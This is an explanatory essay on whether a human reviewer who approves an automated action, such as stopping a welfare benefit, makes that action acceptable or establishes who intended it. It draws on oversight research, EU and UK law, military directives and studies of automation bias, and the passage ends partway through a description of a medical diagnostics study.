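# Human in the loop: does a human reviewer settle who intended an automated action?

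## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's action before it takes effect. Armies, hospitals, insurers and welfare offices use this arrangement, and so do people who let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) book travel or edit files. When someone challenges an automated decision, the organisation behind it often replies that a person reviewed it, implying both that the review made the action acceptable and that it made somebody accountable. Critics object that a reviewer's presence does not show who intended the particular action, or why.

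In an ordinary case at a welfare office, software compares a claimant's file with payroll records, finds a mismatch and proposes to stop the claimant's benefit. The proposal appears on an official's screen with a line of explanation. The official clicks "approve", and the payment stops.

The example is invented, but real departments are doing something similar. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for closer examination. The department says its staff will always make the decision on these claims. Unlike the software in the invented example, the model does not draft the decision.

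Suppose the software is changed slightly so that the system stops the payment at midnight unless the official, who watches a list of pending cases, steps in first. The official is then on the loop, which means the system acts by default, and a person watches and can stop or change what it does. If the system stops payments with nobody watching, people are out of the loop. A bill introduced in New Zealand in May 2026 would permit automated decisions on every kind of benefit, according to the opposition Green Party, which condemned the bill in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026).

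Whether a task suits prior approval or supervision depends partly on how quickly decisions must be made. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends prior approval for separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision where a person could not decide fast enough. By that test, stopping a benefit suits prior approval, because it is a separate action and an office can usually wait a day for it. Saving staff time is a reason against requiring approval. Christopher Luxon, New Zealand's prime minister, told Parliament that automated tools free staff to help people with more complex needs, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *Another bungle over benefits*.

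### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is causal. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. This role is corrective and works like a switch.

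If the official is away, the claimant keeps the money under a gate until the official returns, but loses it under a switch. An influential scale of automation places the two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale makes a difference in kind look like one more step, and the difference in what happens to the claimant suggests they are right.

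Under this definition, an official whose sign-off is compulsory is always in the loop, even if the click has become routine. No payment can be stopped without that sign-off. A supervisor on the loop who looks at a case and leaves it alone makes no causal difference to that payment, although they would have caught a faulty one. If the supervisor steps in, the intervention is necessary to that result.

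None of this indicates how carefully the person reviews each case. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is not overseeing anything. They reserve the term "oversight" for the corrective role, and say it also requires preparation and a real ability to intervene. A well-prepared supervisor who can intervene may therefore protect claimants better than a bored official who must approve every case, though most people would guess the opposite from the two phrases.

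Timing matters too, at least for people on the loop. Some watch the system as it runs and can stop a decision before it takes effect. Others read the logs afterwards. An official who reviews last week's stopped payments every Monday can change the settings for next week, but that is too late for a claimant who missed rent on Friday. Still others set limits in advance, such as a rule that the system may never stop a payment to a household with an infant, and revise them as they see how the system behaves. Baum and Laux expect this advance control to matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to follow case by case.

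A person is only ever in the loop for a particular decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. Similarly, the welfare official is in the loop for stopping the payment but may have had no role in the earlier choice to bring up this claimant's file.

### How much the reviewer can change

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a person's answer can change the result, using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. It models the setup as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle, here the human) a question, and continue with the answer.

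A program might query a human and produce the same output whatever the answer. Chiodo and colleagues therefore count a query as real only if its possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. They let the human halt the program at any query but do not count a halt as an output. They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real queries.

In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries to the human. It computes a result that does not depend on the human, who can only let it through or stop it. In an endpoint action, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and outputs the human's answer. In an involved interaction, it makes more than one, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand, and works on each answer before making the next query. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate these set-ups with a route planner, and the benefit office fits the same pattern.

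| Set-up | Route planner | Benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The official approves or rejects a proposal to stop the payment |
| Endpoint action | The driver picks one of several routes | The official chooses whether to continue, reduce, suspend or stop the payment |
| Involved interaction | The driver settles when to travel, how often to stop and what kind of route to prefer, while the planner recalculates | The official says which deposits are wages, the system recalculates, the official adds a hospital stay, and so on |

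Baum and Laux would count an official who clicks "approve" as in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would call the same official a trivial monitor, a role they group with on-the-loop arrangements. These classifications are compatible because Baum and Laux ask whether the action can go ahead without the official, and Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the official can do more than approve or reject it. A department could therefore truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop even if that person can only say yes or no.

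"Trivial" is a harsh word for this, though, because it describes the computation and ignores the stakes. The official's refusal may look like an absence of output, but to the claimant it means the money keeps coming. Chiodo and colleagues grant that the power to stop a machine plays a crucial role in safety.

They prefer involved interaction where it is feasible, because every real question reveals something about what the machine is working on. It is also more manageable, since a person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but can't choose from the equivalent list of more than a million options. The drawback, which they consider unavoidable, is that after a long exchange between official and system, it is hard to establish which answer led to the result. If the official only clicks once at the end, anybody can name the person who did it, but that person may well have contributed least.

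### From the cockpit to the benefit office

The phrase comes from control engineering, where it referred to a literal feedback loop. Sensors measure what a machine is doing, a controller compares the measurement with a target, actuators make a correction, and the sensors measure again. "Man in the Loop", a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* written for NASA (Smith, 1967), treats the pilot as one component of such a loop. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot. Engineers described the pilot with equations, including a reaction delay of usually 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, or put test subjects into simulators and observed how they coped.

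Smith also wrote that a pilot needs two things to be in command, enough information to exercise judgement and adequate means to interrupt or alter any automatic function. A pilot who may have to take over must already be monitoring actively. The welfare official with one line of explanation and an "approve" button has the means to interrupt, but it is much less clear that the official has enough information to exercise judgement.

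Soldiers and politicians applied the phrase to weapons, and also used it to reassure the public. During the Cold War, Hill and Gerras (2024) write, American leaders promised that a "human in the loop" would always control nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that a human operator can override, and those that need no human at all. It also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Supervision can be this limited even when an operator is able to override the weapon. The report discusses an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, and quotes Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who describes its operators as having half a second to override it and little willingness to do so. Psychologists call this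 tendency to follow a machine's output, and to overlook evidence against it, automation bias.

France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) forbade any decision appraising human conduct that rested solely on automatic processing of data describing someone's profile or personality. A European directive of 1995 gave people a similar right, and the EU's current data protection law keeps the word "solely". Bygrave (2000) argued in *Minding the machine* that a decision can be solely automated even though an office formally ascribes it to a person, if nobody actively assessed the machine's result first. On that reading, the benefit decision would still be automated in law if a reviewer absent-mindedly clicked to approve it. The European Commission had also feared that officials would give too much weight to a result that merely looked objective.

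In *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones (2017) contrasts a European right, which protects the dignity of the person affected, with an American tradition that promoted full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. The phrase has since spread much further, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to systems ranging from lethal drones to cancer diagnostics.

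Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" is used too widely. By analogy with greenwashing, they use "humanwashing" for language about human involvement that presents a system as favourably as possible and omits uncomfortable facts about it. They point out that "loop" has two meanings. In a control loop, information comes in and instructions go back out. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" about a project is only passing on information, and normally expects no action. A decision about a benefit, they argue, does not closely resemble either, because its outcome does not routinely flow back to the sources of the data.

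Wilson and colleagues' argument about the metaphor is weaker than their argument about evidence. People often use worn-out metaphors without confusion, and Baum and Laux show that "in the loop" can have an exact meaning. But Wilson and colleagues also advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human has on the decisions, and what work demonstrates it. The British department's assurance that staff will always decide specifies who makes the decision, but not how long that person spends on a file or how often officials find that the model has pointed them to the wrong one. Organisations may also have a legal motive to stay vague. A European proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, and Wilson and colleagues think this exclusion gave organisations an incentive to claim a human in the loop and say no more.

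### Who must answer, who must pay, and who meant it

A human reviewer is appealing partly for reasons other than catching errors. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) explains this in terms of trust: if a machine does harm, somebody will bear the consequences and so has a reason to keep mistakes down. This argument combines several ideas, and in the benefit office some of them can hold without the others.

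In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the stopped payment, the forum might be a tribunal, a line manager or a parliament. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability, the giving of reasons, as the first step in that relationship. The answerable person is the one others can properly ask for reasons. If the claimant telephones and the official can only say that the system flagged the file, the claimant has reached a person but still hasn't been given a reason for stopping the payment.

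Some claimants cannot get a person to explain an automated decision. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, describes Robert Austin, a father who was living in a car in Texas with his young daughter in 2022. They qualified for food stamps, cash assistance and health cover for the child, but the state turned them down. Austin phoned repeatedly and never reached anyone who could explain the refusals. Lawyers later traced the refusals to an automated eligibility system.

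A person can also be accountable for a decision they never saw. In August 2026 the Otago Daily Times reported that New Zealand's welfare ministry had wrongly suspended benefits because it could not keep up with the forms a new law required from claimants. Louise Upston, the responsible minister, first told Parliament that no main benefits had been wrongly cut, then said under further questioning that delays had "possibly" led to cuts. The ministry apologised and paid the money back. An opposition member said Upston should either explain how many people had lost payments or resign. Parliament was acting as a forum, and it could hold Upston to account without anyone showing that she had opened a claimant's file.

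Liability is a narrower legal duty to pay or be punished, and it may or may not depend on what anyone intended. A department that wrongly withholds a benefit can owe the arrears even if every official acted in good faith. But a court would have to determine what an official intended before punishing them for stopping a payment out of malice.

"A person reviewed it" can answer three separate questions: whether anyone checked the action, who is accountable for it, and who intended it and why. A good answer to one may not help with the others. For example, a 1988 American law, which The Contrarian cites, bars agencies from cutting off a benefit because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. An agency that obeys this law has checked the action, but that doesn't show what anyone wanted the decision to achieve.

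A person's intention is, roughly, what they aim to do and why. Two officials might receive the same proposal about the same claimant. One reads the file, concludes that the claimant has started a job, and approves the proposal because people with that income do not qualify. The other has forty cases left at ten to five and approves it to clear the screen. A log that records only a name, a time and the word "approved" would not show this difference in intention.

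## The case that human review makes an automated action acceptable

An organisation that answers a complaint by pointing to the name in such a log is relying on an argument, most of which it leaves unstated. The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can stop the action.
2. The reviewer knows enough to judge it.
3. The reviewer does judge it, in this case and on its merits.
4. By letting it proceed, the reviewer becomes answerable for it.

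The defender concludes that stopping the benefit was acceptable, because a capable person examined the proposal and could have refused it. The defender also concludes that someone is accountable for the action, because the claimant, the line manager and the tribunal now know whom to ask for reasons.

People rely on versions of this argument outside computing. A pharmacist checks a doctor's prescription, and a company requires a second signature on large payments. In both cases, "acceptable" means that the procedure was sound, not that the outcome was right. A careful official can apply a harsh rule correctly, and the claimant may still have good reason to object to the rule.

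Crootof and colleagues come close to the same argument when they write that a person might legitimately be responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Their example is a physician who weighs information from software but makes the final decision. An organisation that says "a person reviewed it" tends to assert that the reviewer is responsible without addressing whether the reviewer had all four.

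### Petrov and the false alarm

Defenders of human review often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a command centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he had no authority to launch anything. He told them it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

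Petrov satisfied the first three premises about as well as anyone could. He could keep the warning from reaching the leadership as a confirmed attack. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he judged this particular alarm instead of passing it on. He also used his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the satellites could not supply.

This is still only one case, and it is famous because it ended well. Petrov said in later interviews that he had not been certain, and that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on. If so, the arrangement's safety depended on who was working that night.

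Petrov is famous for a refusal, whereas an organisation that says "a person reviewed it" is nearly always defending something the person approved. His refusal shows that a reviewer can prevent a disaster, but not that whatever a reviewer approves is acceptable.

Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He left a worse written record than the benefit office did, but he could still explain his reasons decades later.

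### Respect, and someone to complain to

Other arguments for human review, such as the one from the dignity of the person affected, do not depend on the reviewer catching a mistake. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong version of the dignity argument from a weak one. In the strong version, a human presence is itself a form of respect, because a machine that makes a serious decision about someone reduces that person to their data. In the weak version, the human's presence matters only if they do something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or hearing an objection. Crootof and colleagues think the weak version may be easier to accept, and note that the law professor Tal Zarsky has dismissed the strong one as "neo-Luddite".

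A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that respect requires courts and other bureaucracies to give people a hearing from someone who can understand what a prison stay or the loss of a benefit would be like. It cites the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that the person who hears a case must be the one who decides it. A sympathetic official who listens to the claimant but cannot change the result doesn't meet this standard, and neither does an official who decides without hearing from the claimant.

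Dignity matters more in some settings than in others. Crootof and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a human decision before a defence system shoots down an incoming missile. But they suggest that dignity and the need for reasons might justify keeping a judge at the centre of sentencing, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately. Someone who defends human review this way accepts some loss of accuracy, so they can't also defend it as a way to reduce errors.

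Putting an official's name on a decision also gives the claimant someone to write to. Robert Austin, the Texan father who phoned repeatedly about his food stamps, never had that. Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law that makes companies publish the name and number of a person who can handle complaints about "electronic self-help", such as disabling a customer's product remotely. That person can be useful without having approved the original action, provided they have the power to reverse it. So the wish for a named human is at least as strong a reason for a right of appeal as for review beforehand.

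A human's presence can also reassure people without good reason. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. They infer that adding a person could make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the reasons that person gives are accurate.

### Nine jobs for a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues say that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles, which the examples in the right-hand column apply to the benefit office.

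| Role | Purpose | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | The official notices that the wages belong to another person with the same name |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | The official halts every case after the system flags thousands overnight |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | The official explains which income counted and why |
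| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | The official hears the claimant before deciding |
| Accountability | Give others someone to hold liable or to censure | The official's name goes on the letter |
| Stand-in | Demonstrate that someone has done something about the risks of automation | The department mentions the official whenever a journalist calls |
| Friction | Slow the system down | The office can stop only as many payments as officials have time to approve |
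| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A staffing agreement protects the post |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | The official enters the claimant's answers and translates the result |

One person can hold several of these roles, but the roles require different things. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to justify decisions needs to understand how the machine reached them, but does not need the power to change them. An official who understands the software thoroughly but cannot override it may therefore explain decisions very well without being able to correct them. Slowness helps when the reviewer is there to add friction, but is dangerous when the reviewer has to take over from a failing autopilot.

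A reviewer may only need to be present to absorb blame. Crootof and colleagues use two terms from earlier researchers to describe this. A "liability sponge" is a person who absorbs legal and moral responsibility. A "moral crumple zone" is the nearest human, who absorbs it in a way that protects the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

Their example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members accidentally transfer steering between stations. The notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

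The captain had to answer for the collision, although he had not known enough to judge what his own order would do. An organisation can therefore hold someone accountable without meeting the conditions that would make this fair, and a name on a decision is poor evidence that the named person knew enough to judge it.

Some roles are also easy to disguise. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs can readily argue that a machine needs them to correct its errors. Sometimes this is true, but if the real purpose is to protect the job, nobody has much reason to check whether the errors are falling.

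### What the law tests

Legislators and regulators have turned parts of the four-premise argument into legal tests. Some of these tests concern the reviewer's involvement and others the reviewer's competence, but hardly any concern the purpose of the action.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the right applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that can point to a real human decision is therefore not covered by the rule. The law also makes exceptions for contracts, for decisions that other laws authorise, and for explicit consent.

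The Court of Justice of the European Union made this escape harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court relied on the finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Law360 interprets the ruling as covering banks where people took part in the decision but followed the score. The law firm Bristows says in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition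 in principle, so the person affected doesn't have to invoke it. The case then returned to the German court, which had to consider whether a national exemption applied, according to Michalsons, another law firm.

By this reasoning, if the officials at a benefit office approve nearly everything the software proposes, the software's proposal may already be the decision. A high approval rate is a good way to detect a rubber stamp, but it can also wrongly flag careful officials, who will agree with an accurate system nearly every time. The difference only shows when the system is wrong, and the overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of what officials do in those cases. As the court applied it, Article 22 tests human involvement by considering how much the automated result settles the outcome. It does not directly test what the reviewer knows, and it has nothing to do with what anyone wanted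 the decision to achieve.

The EU's AI Act focuses more on competence. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The privacy professionals' association IAPP explains in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations using a system must give its overseers training, authority and support.

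When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. A mistaken match can also do serious harm in those settings.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes decisions on welfare benefits, credit and recruitment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Public authorities that already have a high-risk system in use when the rules begin have until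 2 August 2030 to comply, so claimants could wait nearly four more years for this protection.

In her opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, Victoria McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. Companies do have a lot of freedom to choose the person, but the Act provides for fines. A bigger limitation is that Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are *able* to do. A system could come with clear explanations and a stop button and still have an overseer who reads nothing. The "intended purpose" mentioned in the text is the use for which the provider designed the system, not anybody's reason for stopping a particular claimant's money.

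Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not have such involvement. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data.

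The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, says much more about what "meaningful" requires. Its draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
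- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. By this standard, the official who reads through last week's stopped payments every Monday has had no meaningful involvement in them, even if the official reads them carefully.

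The ICO's criteria cover the first three premises well and combine involvement with competence, but they do not cover the reviewer's purpose. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. If the manager had been looking for an excuse to get rid of the employee and studied the records carefully for that reason, the manager's involvement would still be meaningful. The motive might well be a problem under employment law, but the test for automated decisions would not reveal it.

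The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An opportunity that nobody uses would apparently be enough to meet that bar.

British law also gives organisations a reason to overstate their reviewers' involvement. People affected by solely automated significant decisions are entitled to receive information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These particular safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

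The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require anyone to approve each shot. People can exercise judgement earlier, as they do with the Aegis system on American warships. Davidovic (2022) describes in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* how a commander selects "doctrines" in advance that give Aegis more autonomy against some kinds of threat and less against others.

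The directive also covers competence by requiring training, as well as controls that operators can understand. It is the only one of these rules that mentions the intentions of the people in charge. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must stop or seek further instructions. This ties the weapon to the purpose of an operation, which may not specify individual targets. For example, a commander may intend to defend a ship against incoming aircraft without having any particular aircraft in mind.

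### Whether requiring review makes things worse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a more basic objection than that these tests should be stricter. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems, and make it easier for vendors and agencies to avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

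Experiments can test Green's first claim, which is about what reviewers can do. Working conditions are part of the problem. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025) reports Green's remark that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review.

The second claim is about politics, and one of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin court's use of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because its maker kept the method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using it, with warnings about its limits. The court reasoned in part that a judge remains free to rely on some parts of the assessment and reject others. The judge's discretion thus helped justify using a program whose workings neither the judge nor Loomis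 could examine.

This objection is serious where a doubtful system is approved because human review is promised. It is weaker where the agency would have bought the system anyway and run it without review. A legislator deciding whether to require review needs to know which situation applies, and that can't be determined from Green's count of policies.

Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, objects that review can reduce safety. Some defensive weapons have to react faster than a person can. Others involve hundreds of drones that share information and change course together, and an operator may be unable to follow them. If such a system makes fewer mistakes without a human in the loop, it is hard to justify requiring one on safety grounds. Davidovic would keep a human in the loop wherever tests show that it helps.

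Davidovic has a subtler worry about how developers test weapons. They test a system together with its trained operators and, if the combination performs badly, adjust the display or the training until it performs well. She imagines software that identifies legitimate targets better than people can. During testing, operators keep distrusting it when a target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one, or when lights flash in a corner of the screen. After the developers remove the misleading information, the operators rely on the software more often, and later checks show that they were right to.

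Accuracy has improved, but the developers have also made the operators more likely to agree with the system. The operators may be highly trained and can still refuse, but the developers have removed some of the occasions on which they would have. Davidovic concludes that human control of this kind may be an illusion.

That seems too strong as a general conclusion. Good instruments always leave things out, and a pilot whose display omits distracting readings still controls the aircraft. The danger in Davidovic's example comes later, when the object next to the target really is a school bus and the display no longer shows it. So developers need to test operators on cases where the software is wrong, and check that the display still contains what they need to notice the mistake. If developers only measure how often operators reach the expected answer, they could end up with operators who simply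 agree with the software, and mistake that agreement for judgement.

Davidovic also doubts that approving each target separately has moral value in itself. An operator may pick out one armed combatant based on certain information, or may mark out an area and tell the system to attack anyone there who meets the same description. She sees no significant moral difference between the two if the information is equally good. A defender of individual approval could reply that the information rarely stays equally good, since people can move or surrender after the operator has marked out the area. Davidovic can accept this because it is a point about accuracy, but the defender then has to show that checking each target later makes a difference.

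### Bad review or useless review

Defenders of human review can reply that these objections are to bad review, and that the remedy is to improve it. If an official has two minutes and one line of explanation, the department could provide more time and the whole file. If a display hides the evidence against a machine's suggestion, designers can make it visible.

Michigan's use of MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud, provides some support for this reply. Without human involvement, MiDAS accused people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found errors in 93 per cent of these accusations, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every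 finding of fraud.

Both sides can use these figures. The reviewed accusations were wrong less than half as often as the unreviewed ones, although the comparison was not an experiment and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, more than four in ten of the people Michigan accused after a human review were wrongly accused.

Crootof and colleagues offer a more constructive version of the defence. They criticise policymakers for assuming that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice the person's job changes, often into one that people do badly, such as staying alert for hours while nothing happens.

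They recommend that regulators decide what the reviewer is for and then regulate the whole system, including its design, the training and the organisation around it. The nuclear industry learned this from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators there made the accident worse, but their instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Being more careful would not have given the operators that information.

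The defenders' reply can become impossible to refute, because anyone can label a failed review a bad one after the event. To avoid this, defenders have to specify in advance what good review requires and then check whether it works. Green proposes something similar. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan democratically. Green presents this as a shift from human to institutional oversight, but it still allows any human reviewer who can be shown to help.

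Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned the human in the loop as a tool for governing AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

This would separate the two conclusions of the original argument. A bank could make a senior executive accountable for an AI system without claiming that anyone had reviewed each of its actions. This has an advantage over blaming a junior reviewer, because the executive can change the system, its budget and its staffing. The executive can also explain why the bank chose the system and what limits it set. But if a customer asks why the bank froze their account on a particular morning, the executive may never have known about the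 freeze.

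## Whether reviewers judge the cases put before them

The welfare official who approves each stopped payment at least sees the case, unlike a bank executive who never hears about a frozen account. But this helps the claimant only if the official knows enough to judge the case and does judge it. These are the second and third premises of the argument for human review, and experiments and records can test them because they are about how people behave at work.

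### Why people follow a machine's advice

The main threat to the third premise is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to studies of aviation. An official who approves a proposal shows this bias only when they have, or could easily get, evidence that the proposal is wrong.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that result from this. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the official stops a payment although the payslip in the file shows someone else's date of birth. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when the official never opens the file of a claimant who has been underpaid for a year because the software checks only for overpayments. Requiring approval for every action does little to prevent errors of omission, since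 the official sees only the actions the software proposes.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

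Volume and time pressure encourage reviewers to approve proposals without judging them. An official who reviews 60 proposals in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, but at 300 proposals that falls to 84 seconds. Checking also rarely finds an error when the software is good. If one proposal in 50 is wrong, the official will read an average of 49 files without changing anything before reaching one that needs correcting, and the manager will notice only that the queue is moving slowly.

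Loss of practice is an older worry, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer do the task lose the skill, and they understand less of what is happening when they need to step in. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. In the benefit office, an official who once worked out entitlements by hand may still recognise an odd result that a recruit would miss, because the recruit has only ever approved proposals and has nothing to compare it with.

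A reviewer may also see only the system's own account of the case. The official's single line of explanation states why the software suspects the claimant and leaves out anything in the claimant's favour. To disagree, the official would need information from elsewhere, such as a telephone call or a letter from the employer. Sometimes another part of the organisation already has the missing fact. Before this year's American strike on an Iranian school, for example, the military missed an intelligence analyst's note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

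Chatbots may make all this worse, because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Defense One (2026) reports related research from the Wharton business school, in which people using language models scrutinised the results less and less, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

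Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that looks for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases in a set of 200 ultrasound scans. Five cardiologists then read the scans with and without it. With the AI, they worked faster and agreed with one another more, but they did not diagnose the condition any better. They would have caught every severe case if they had followed the AI on those scans.

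### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice that a machine is failing. They asked 48 physicians, a count that includes 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate when its developers tested it.

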